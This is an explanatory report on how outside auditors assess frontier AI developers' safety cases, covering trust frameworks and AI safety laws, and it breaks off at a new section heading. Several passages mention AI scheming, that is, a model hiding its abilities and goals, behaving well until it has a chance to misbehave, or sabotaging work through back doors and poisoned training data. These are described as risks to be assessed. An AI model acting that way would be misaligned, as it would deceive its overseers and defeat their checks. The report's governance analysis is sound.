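# How External Auditors Assess the Trustworthiness of Frontier AI Developers' Safety Cases

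## What a safety case is and why its author must be judged too

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides. An auditor is any person or body outside the developer that judges the case, whether the developer hired it, invited it or did neither. No auditor can rerun every test or read every internal message, so auditors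 must also judge the developer itself.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has to explain why the test results give enough assurance. A list of good practices the developer followed or a collection of relevant test results is not a safety case by itself. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Take an invented example. A company wants to put a chat model, Heron, on its public website, and it writes this case:

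| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next six months, Heron on the company's website will not give a person without scientific training enough help to make a nerve agent. |
| Sub-claim 1 | Heron does not know enough to guide anyone through the hardest steps. |
| Evidence for 1 | On 300 questions that chemists wrote, Heron answered 20% correctly. Trained chemists answered 70%. |
| Sub-claim 2 | Nobody outside the company can teach Heron the rest. |
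| Evidence for 2 | The model stays on the company's servers, and the website offers no way to retrain it. |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these rows. A model that fails questions a chemist can answer cannot coach a beginner, and if nobody can improve the model for six months, it will still fail those questions in month six. The stated setting matters as much as the test score, because if the company starts letting customers retrain Heron, sub-claim 2 no longer holds and the company needs a new case.

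A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. One reviewer might object that the testers asked Heron each question once, while a determined user would try fifty times. The company can answer that by rerunning the test with fifty tries per question. Another reviewer might object that the questions test recall, when a beginner mostly needs help after an experiment goes wrong. More runs of the same test wouldn't resolve this doubt, so either the company can build a different test, or everyone can assess the doubt, accept it openly and record it as a residual doubt.

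Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1% over the deployment period as an example threshold for catastrophe. Both figures are illustrative, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand, so a model well below the second threshold could still far exceed the first.

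### From reactors to AI models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways after two disasters in 1987 and 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In each industry the regulator moved from prescribing designs to setting goals and leaving the operator to show how it would meet them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a system know it best and that fixed rules lag behind fast-moving technology. This makes authorship a problem, because the party that knows the most about the system usually also has the most at stake in its approval.

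The standard warning about safety cases comes from the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed showed how a safety case can become paperwork that adds little to safety. More generally, there is little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that few empirical studies have examined this. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive proof that they help.

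Clymer and colleagues applied the method to catastrophic AI risk in March 2024, cataloguing the arguments a developer might use. That August, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) announced a research programme on safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. In October, its researchers worked with others from the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research to sketch a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system hides its abilities and aims while pursuing its own goals (Apollo Research, *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, 2024). Several of today's auditors therefore helped design the kind of document they now review.

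AI companies came to safety cases through their safety frameworks, which are published rules for when a model counts as dangerous and what the developer will then do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in theirs. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues add that a proper case must show both that the company kept its own rules and why keeping them makes the risk acceptable. For example, if models below some capability threshold count as safe under the framework, the case must justify that threshold.

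Developers now publish both formal safety cases and looser risk reports. Google DeepMind's case that its models cannot yet scheme dangerously is formal, with explicit claims and evidence for each. Anthropic's risk reports set out the risks from its models and why the company judges them acceptable. The first, a pilot on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, covered nine ways a misaligned model could help set up a later catastrophe, including hiding back doors in code and poisoning the training data of future models, according to METR (2025). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), says that for each type of risk, the August 2026 report covers current capabilities, behaviour, mitigations and the overall level of risk. A risk report works as a safety case, though readers may have to piece its argument together themselves. METR's reviewers begin their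 reviews by summarising Anthropic's case, then assess it.

### The auditors and public testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it makes significant use of free access to their models. Besides reviewing Anthropic's reports, it ran a pilot assessment in early 2026 of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and published the results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

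Apollo Research specialises in testing AI models for scheming. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and has since run evaluations for all the major laboratories, according to *About Apollo*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission) and that a separate team would build safety products, beginning with a monitor for AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026).

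Testing models is the main work of two government bodies, and their results can support a safety case or count against one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its position has since weakened. In November an Associated Press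 story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House.

Others review a safety case without inside access to the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, for instance, is an academic-style review based on the published case and limited contact with the company.

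### Do frontier AI cases deserve the name?

AI researchers justify borrowing the safety case method on the grounds that safety-critical industries already use it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this reason holds only if the AI version keeps the techniques that made the original worth copying, and they find that it mostly drops a central one. In safety engineering, the case is a "through-life" document. Engineers begin it with the design and revise it until the system goes out of service, so it records which hazards they foresaw and what they changed as a result. Frontier AI cases tend to start once the model exists, and to argue that it is safe because the developer found nothing wrong in testing. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its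 development, and test flights that end without a crash are one step among many.

They also criticize how safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case is used to rubber-stamp a decision.

The scope of this criticism is debatable. Clymer and colleagues cover only deployment, but they say that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions, and Buhl and colleagues note that some industries write the case before the system exists. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points, and the rigour of the testing methods, but still find the treatment thin. However, the evidence for traditional safety cases is weak, as Habli himself has acknowledged, so departing from the tradition need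 not produce a worse result.

The omission matters in practice for an auditor, though, because a developer's care or carelessness shows in choices about training data and design made months before release, and a case that starts at release can leave those choices out. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues, whose survey of open problems they read as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it.

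Another worry, which predates AI, is that a person whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often leave out important hazards and that evaluators may not notice the omissions. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, proposed replacing the safety case with a "risk case" that focuses on how the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both, with a team of outside experts arguing the risk case as if the AI system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues answer that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and would prefer that developers simply collect evidence.

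### Why the argument cannot be judged alone

An opposing team can challenge what a safety case says, but it has a harder time challenging what the developer left out. The developer chooses the tests, holds the data and writes the argument, and it gains from approval, which lets it release a product.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of getting a reassuring score on any one test of this kind. If the company ran a single test on Heron and reported it, a reassuring score is fairly good evidence that Heron is safe. But the document could be worded identically if the company ran five independent tests and reported only the most reassuring score. A dangerous model would then produce a reassuring score 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so the auditor would learn almost nothing from the score.

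The miss rate can rise without anyone cheating. Testers may unknowingly raise it because they lack the skill to draw out a model's full abilities, and managers may unknowingly raise it by giving testers three days instead of three weeks. The auditor therefore has to assess the developer's skill, its concern for the people who bear the risk, and its honesty. Research on trust calls these qualities competence, benevolence and integrity.

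Outside review narrows the gap but does not close it. For the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic gave its reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2025) then obtained further non-public evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. This made the review far better informed than the public text would have allowed, but the extra evidence still came from the company under review. One remedy is to use tests that the developer has never seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISSI and keeps private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance.

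Not all developers have promised even this much outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework half marks on third-party replication because the company commits to seeking expert input but not to letting outsiders reproduce or audit its results. As thezvi noted, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review by the time the company published its August 2026 risk report.

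### Trust in the model, the developer and the document

Writers on AI safety apply the word "trustworthy" to different things. Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts. "Trustworthiness" in this scheme describes the AI model and does not cover whether the company is honest. A developer supports the claim by testing the model's behaviour in many circumstances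 and arguing that the behaviour will last, which is hard if the model might be behaving well only until it finds a good opportunity to misbehave.

Trust in the developer depends on whether its people and the organisation looked hard for danger and reported what they found. Trust in the document is narrower still, and depends on whether the stated evidence supports the stated conclusion. The model, the developer and the document can differ in how much trust they deserve. A scrupulous company can build a dangerous model and say so, a company that buried a failed test can publish an argument with no visible flaw, and a careless argument can reach a true conclusion.

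In May, METR (2026) gave a narrow verdict on a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued there that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. The reviewers wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism applies only to the document, so an auditor who wants to know whether the models are dangerous, or whether Anthropic was careless or dishonest, needs other evidence.

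## Competence, benevolence and integrity as questions an auditor can answer

An auditor who wants to judge the developer as well as its safety case needs a way to sort what they learn about the developer. The most widely used scheme comes from research on trust at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) set out to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. Earlier writers had listed between one and ten characteristics that make someone worth trusting. Mayer and colleagues argued that three account for most of what makes someone trustworthy: ability (which many researchers call competence), benevolence and integrity.

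### What the three qualities mean

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. On this definition, people can cooperate without trust. If an outside power will punish the other party for cheating, you have little to lose by dealing with them. A regulator that could inspect every model and shut down any company would need to trust developers very little. An auditor who sees only part of the evidence has to trust the developer about the rest.

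*Measuring Trust Inside Organisations* (Dietz and Den Hartog, 2006) distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the trusted party, from trusting, which is something the other party does. People may distrust a careful developer or trust a careless one. The auditor should therefore report on the developer's trustworthiness and let readers decide how much to trust the company.

Competence means having the skills to get results in a particular area. Mayer and colleagues stress that it does not carry over from one area to another. For example, a firm may trust an employee with technical analysis but keep them away from an important customer. Similarly, a company that excels at training AI models may be poor at working out whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

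Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit to itself. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it.

Someone has integrity if they stick to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. Consistency isn't enough, because a company that always put profit above everything else would also be consistent. People judge integrity by whether someone's past actions are consistent, whether their words match their actions, whether they seem to have a sense of justice, and what credible third parties say about them.

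Mayer and colleagues argue that each quality can vary without the others. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but feel no attachment to the junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A devoted mentor who misreads office politics can also do damage. An AI company could describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway, or care a great deal about the public but miss the danger. Researchers have separately tested by experiment whether people can tell the three qualities apart when they judge someone.

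Dietz and Den Hartog add a fourth quality, predictability, which means consistent and regular behaviour. Mayer and colleagues had considered it and left it out, giving the example of a boss who predictably punishes people for bringing bad news, so nobody brings it. Predictability is therefore not a reason to trust anyone, but it affects how well a good record predicts future behaviour, and a safety case usually makes a claim about the months ahead. If a developer tested three models thoroughly and rushed the fourth, its average record overstates how far an auditor can rely on it. Predictability does not need its own heading, because an auditor can ask under each of the other three whether the company has behaved that way every time.

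Dietz and Den Hartog also point out that "A trusts B" is incomplete. The full statement is that A trusts B to do X, or not to do Y, in circumstances Z. For example, an auditor might trust a company to report its cyber security tests in full as long as no competitor is about to release a rival model. Telling readers this is much more useful than telling them the company is trustworthy.

### Machines and appropriate trust

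Engineers adopted the scheme to explain why people rely too much or too little on autopilots and factory controllers. In Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), ability becomes performance (what the machine does), integrity becomes process (how it does it) and benevolence becomes purpose (why somebody built it). For Heron, the chat model from the invented safety case, performance would cover its scores on the chemists' questions, process would cover how it arrives at its answers, and purpose would cover what the company built it to do. Benevolence translates less well than the other two because, as Lee and See acknowledge, a machine has no intentions. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so an auditor assessing purpose has to examine the company.

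Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. As an example of too much trust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper mill operators showed too little trust when they rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them.

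Calibration is a good standard for audits too. An audit succeeds if it lowers confidence in a developer that deserves less. Lee and See add two finer requirements. Resolution means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, so an auditor who calls every developer "broadly adequate" has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. An auditor might trust a company's cyber tests but not its biology tests, or might withdraw that trust when the testing team leaves.

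They also report that people monitor a machine less once they trust it highly, and that their trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults. An auditor who reviews the same developer year after year could likewise come to trust it more and check a little less each time.

### Applications to AI

Much of the work that applies the scheme to AI concerns the technology. In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) start from the three qualities plus predictability and ask which technical methods could support them, grouping the methods under fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. They also describe a "chain of trust" that runs from collecting data through choosing an algorithm to presenting its output, since people can gain or lose trust at any stage.

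Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, doubt that this approach works for the general public. They find it "oddly anthropomorphic" to credit a machine with benevolence or integrity. They also argue that ordinary people cannot assess AI systems, often do not know when they are dealing with one, and cannot realistically refuse to. They think the public can only trust the wider system of rules and enforcement, which needs documentation that outsiders can audit. The first objection is weaker when applied to a company, because it is made up of people who have intentions. The second is a good reason to have auditors, who can acquire the expertise and access that the public lacks.

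The closest application to auditing is *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 71 people, including data scientists, legal and risk staff, product managers and end users, at 10 organisations that develop, deploy or use large language models. They then looked for signs of ability, benevolence and integrity in how organisations present themselves.

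Organisations cited the researchers they had hired, their published papers and their collaborations with other organisations as evidence of ability. They cited signed contracts, statements of responsible AI principles and new review boards as evidence of benevolence and integrity. They aimed these signals mainly at customers. Balayn and colleagues found no signs of benevolence towards people outside the supply chain, such as artists whose work might end up in training data.

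Many interviewees were unconvinced by the signals and stressed the organisations' profit motive. Others thought the goodwill was real but that the race to develop and adopt models stopped organisations from acting on it. Some customers trusted a supplier's language models because its older machine learning systems had been good, a transfer of trust between areas that Mayer and colleagues warned about. The study also found that organisations have an incentive to gain trust they do not deserve, and can send misleading signals to get it. Some, though, saw deserving trust as a competitive advantage and a reason to improve.

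These findings are preliminary because the researchers had not finished their analysis. They also recruited participants through convenience sampling and referrals, and recorded what people noticed about organisations without checking whether those organisations deserved trust. Still, the study gives auditors a list of signs that should count for little on their own, because a careless company can produce most of them.

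### Questions to put to a developer

Singh and Mayer have already turned the three qualities into a list of questions. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, they cross competence, benevolence and integrity with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency to make a grid of twelve cells. Their running example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. In the cell for integrity and accountability, for instance, they ask whether the AI gives truthful justifications for its decisions.

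Their questions are about an AI system in use, but a safety case auditor needs to ask about the company that built it. Published protocols for auditing AI developers do not appear to use the three qualities as formal criteria, so the sorting in this table is new, and an auditor could reasonably place some rows under a different quality.

| Quality | Question about the developer | Evidence that would answer it | What would count against the developer |
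|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Did its testers draw out everything the model can do? | Test logs, the number of attempts per question, and a repeat of the test by outsiders | Outsiders get much higher scores from the same model within days |
| Competence | Do its staff understand this particular danger? | The background of whoever designed each test, and their written predictions of the results | Nobody who worked on the biology tests has laboratory experience |
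| Competence | Does it find its own mistakes? | A dated list of errors in past tests and reports, with who spotted each one | Outsiders spotted most of the serious errors |
| Benevolence | Does it accept costs to protect people who will never be its customers? | Records of delays, restrictions or spending that no law or contract required | Every costly precaution also protected sales |
| Benevolence | Whose losses does it count when it decides how much risk to accept? | Minutes and drafts from the meetings that set the threshold | The drafts discuss lawsuits and bad publicity but not injuries to outsiders |
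| Integrity | Did it report every test that bears on the claim? | A full list of test runs, set beside the runs in the safety case | The list includes a worse result that the safety case omits |
| Integrity | Does it keep its own published rules? | Dated versions of its safety framework, set beside its release decisions | It weakened a rule just before a release that would have broken it |
| Integrity | Does it describe the risk in the same way in private? | Internal risk assessments from the same month as the public report | Staff privately call a risk serious that the public report calls remote |

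Adding up the answers in this table would be a mistake, although Singh and Mayer suggest doing so with their scorecard to measure trustworthiness. If a company did well on all three competence questions but left out a bad test result, a total would let the good marks offset the omission, even though the omission casts doubt on the test logs that earned those marks.

One piece of evidence can also bear on more than one quality. If a test result is missing, the company may have hidden it, or its record-keeping may be so poor that nobody knew the result existed. Until the auditor finds out which, they should record that the result is missing and the reason is unknown.

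An auditor with a good overall opinion of a developer still needs to check its individual claims. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The users trusted the app overall but checked its individual answers before accepting them, and some would not have used it when more was at stake.

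### Where the scheme fits badly

Mayer and colleagues were explaining why people trust, so they focused on how the trusted party looks to the person trusting. They say explicitly that the perceived level of integrity is what matters for their purpose. An auditor has to find out the facts, and perceptions can be a poor guide to them. Lee and See describe research in which readers trusted a research article more when it came with a formal photograph of the author, and less when the photograph was informal.

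Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, distinguish how trustworthy a system is from the cues people use to judge it. They recommend that the industry adopt "expensive" cues, which take effort or money to produce and so make deception harder. Their paper is about AI systems, but the idea also applies to companies. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a statement of principles, such a statement raises the probability that this developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of careful developers but only 10% of careless ones would hand over their complete test logs, receiving the logs raises that probability from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why auditors should look for evidence that a careless developer would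 find hard or painful to provide.

Two auditors could also read the same file and reach different conclusions because their own outlooks differ. Mayer and colleagues treat a general readiness to trust as a stable trait that varies between people, and Dietz and Den Hartog cite evidence that people tend to fit new information to their existing attitudes. It helps if auditors write down, before opening the file, what would count against the developer. The last column of the table can be used for this.

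Benevolence causes a different problem, because Mayer and colleagues define it as goodwill towards the particular person doing the trusting. An auditor needs to know whether the developer has goodwill towards the people who bear the risk, most of whom it will never meet. The developer's goodwill towards the auditor is irrelevant, and friendly staff and generous access may even make the auditor too lenient. Singh and Mayer come closer to this wider goodwill by asking whether the trusted party cares about "people like me", an idea they take from a study of trust in the US federal government.

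But the public is made up of different groups. Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose AI favours married applicants. A married couple who disapprove of this may think the bank lacks integrity but is benevolent towards them. An AI company could similarly take great care over harms to its paying users and very little over harms to everyone else. An auditor acting for the public therefore has to name the groups at risk and ask about each one.

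Profit makes benevolence even harder to establish, because the definition excludes whatever the company does for its own gain, and many safety measures also protect its reputation and sales. A company that delays a dangerous release may be protecting the public, avoiding a scandal or both, and the auditor can't tell which from the delay alone. Often the auditor can leave the question of motive open. Dietz and Den Hartog do not count compliance under threat of punishment as trust, but the public is just as safe if the threat makes the company comply. Motives matter most where the company could do harm without anyone finding out, or where no law applies.

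A company also has no single mind, whereas the 1995 paper models one individual's trust in another. According to Singh and Mayer, its authors soon explained that they also meant the model to apply to groups and organisations. Not all the evidence supports extending it so simply. Lee and See cite a study in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on ability, benevolence and integrity, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they felt it was fair and supported them.

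An organisation's integrity is hard to audit because the organisation can mislead people without anyone in it lying. Suppose one of Heron's testers writes that the model gave dangerous help in 4 of 50 trials. Her manager's summary says that such help was rare. A colleague who has read only the summary writes in the safety case that testing raised no major concerns, and an executive signs it in good faith. The auditor might interview all four and think well of them, and the safety case would still be misleading. The auditor has to follow the finding from one document to the next and see where it changed. Assessing the company's integrity therefore partly means assessing whether bad news reaches its executives intact. The assessment can also go out of date quickly, since the company's people and procedures may change.

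Finally, integrity depends on principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, and someone has to decide which principles those are. A developer with a weak safety framework could keep every promise in it and still release a dangerous model. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own rules, the developer in effect sets the standard for its own audit. If auditors apply their personal views instead, the verdict depends on who the developer hires. Some of the standard therefore has to come from outside both of them, and the law is the obvious source.

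## What laws and company pledges ask the auditor to decide

An auditor's mandate is the set of instructions it works under, which may come from a law, a contract or a public pledge. It can pose up to three questions about a developer:

- Safety: is the system safe enough to use in the stated setting?
- Compliance: did the developer follow its own safety framework?
- Truth: are the developer's public statements about risk true?

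A company can follow its framework and report its results truthfully but still release a dangerous model. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented chat model, has a framework that allows a public release if the model answers fewer than 40% of the chemists' questions correctly. A new version scores 35%, and the company publishes the score and releases the model. If a model that scores 35% can already coach a beginner through making a nerve agent, the release is dangerous, but an auditor who checks only compliance and truthfulness will find nothing wrong. A company can also break its framework when the model is harmless, for example by running a required test a week late.

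Each question depends on a different mix of competence, benevolence and integrity, though this matching is an interpretation, since the laws and pledges do not use these qualities as criteria. Safety depends heavily on competence, because an honest company with weak tests cannot know whether its model is dangerous. It also depends on benevolence, since someone has to choose how much risk strangers should bear, and on integrity, since the auditor relies on the company for a full set of results. Compliance depends mainly on integrity, in the sense of keeping promises, though a company may also break a promise because it lacks the staff to keep it. Benevolence hardly matters for compliance, because a company can follow every rule it wrote without caring about the public. Truth also depends mainly on integrity, but a false statement may be a mistake, so the auditor needs to know how competent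 the company is before calling it dishonest.

### Three kinds of outside assessment

A mandate also determines what kind of work the auditor does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, divides this work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, which includes reviewing a safety case, outsiders check the developer's own work. They might rerun Heron's 300 questions, check whether those questions cover the steps where beginners usually fail, or trace the reasoning from the scores to the claim that Heron is safe. In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods, such as watching what beginners can achieve with Heron's help or trying to break its safeguards. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. If the company hired chemists to write the 300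 questions, for example, their work may have improved the safety case, but they are now badly placed to judge the questions.

An auditor who confirms a company's test by reviewing its design will not find mistakes in how the company ran it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Rerunning the test might reveal them, but this can require a near-identical model and full records of the original procedure, and models' answers vary between runs anyway. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one might also benefit from robustness assessments. It deliberately left regulatory compliance out of its report, so applying its categories to laws goes further than the Forum did.

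### The rules in force or adopted

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reviews | Standard | How often | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary. | Independent evaluators test the model, and the AI Office reviews the developer's reports | The Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, using criteria that the developer proposes and justifies | Before release, with later updates | The AI Office can require changes, restrict a model, or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
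| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state; no required auditor | The developer's own framework, and a ban on misleading statements | No scheduled audit | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state, including a new oversight office; no required auditor | Similar to California's | No scheduled audit | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
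| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor that the developer hires | The developer's own framework, and the law's rules on reporting and misleading statements | Every year | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | An independent auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board | Whether the company's internal controls work | No announced schedule | No legal penalty |

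### Europe comes closest to asking about safety

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm to the public. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

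Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the company's view that the remaining risk is acceptable, so it works as a safety case. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). This is mostly robustness work. The evaluators contribute test results, while the AI Office does the confirmation by judging whether the company's reasoning is sound. An evaluator could therefore do its whole job without saying whether the model is safe enough to release.

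The Code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a good deal, because the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can demand information from the developer and act on what the experts find.

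The developer still drafts the criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to a body that can reject its reasoning and restrict the model. No American state has given its regulators comparable power over a release.

### Illinois asks about compliance and truth

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Neither state requires confirmation, robustness or supplementation. Outsiders can compare a company's promises with its visible conduct, but they have no right to see anything more.

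Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York. The law firms disagree about how consistent the three states' laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer can use much the same framework in all three states, but only Illinois will require it to pay for an independent audit.

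The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 10(d) requires the auditor to check compliance with all of Section 10. Besides the framework, that section requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether what the developer says about that risk is true.

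The rule on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. To apply it, an auditor has to judge integrity and competence separately. The tester recorded the model giving dangerous help in 4 of 50 trials, and the executive later signed a safety case saying that testing had raised no major concerns. If the company repeated that statement in public, it would be exempt only if the executive had acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable might depend on whether anyone had asked to see the original results.

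*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm companies' "compliance with their own standards". The law does not ask the auditor to decide whether the model is safe enough. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The developer has to describe in its framework how it defines its danger thresholds, but it decides where to put them, so the Heron company could pass with its 40% threshold.

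This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. An auditor can easily catch a company that promised fifty attempts per question and made ten, but will struggle to show that a company broke a promise to "test thoroughly". The law limits this a little, because a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can then see when a company weakens a promise, though the law does not stop it from doing so.

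Even so, the audit should reveal things that disclosure alone would not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and explain why it happened. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. That last requirement comes closest to assessing the organisation itself.

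The Illinois audit is a narrow form of what the Forum calls confirmation. The Forum expects confirmation to cover whether a company's tests met its internal requirements and whether the evidence supports the results. Illinois clearly requires the auditor to check the tests against those requirements. The auditor considers the strength of the evidence only where weak evidence makes a public statement misleading, and the law does not require the auditor to run new tests.

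The state's powers are modest. Only the attorney general can sue, and for a company just above the revenue threshold, the largest fine for a first violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general gets a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the full evidence. The law doesn't let the auditor or the state block a release. Audits happen once a year and new models come out every few months, so much of what the auditor examines will already be in public use.

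### The accord leaves the standard to the companies

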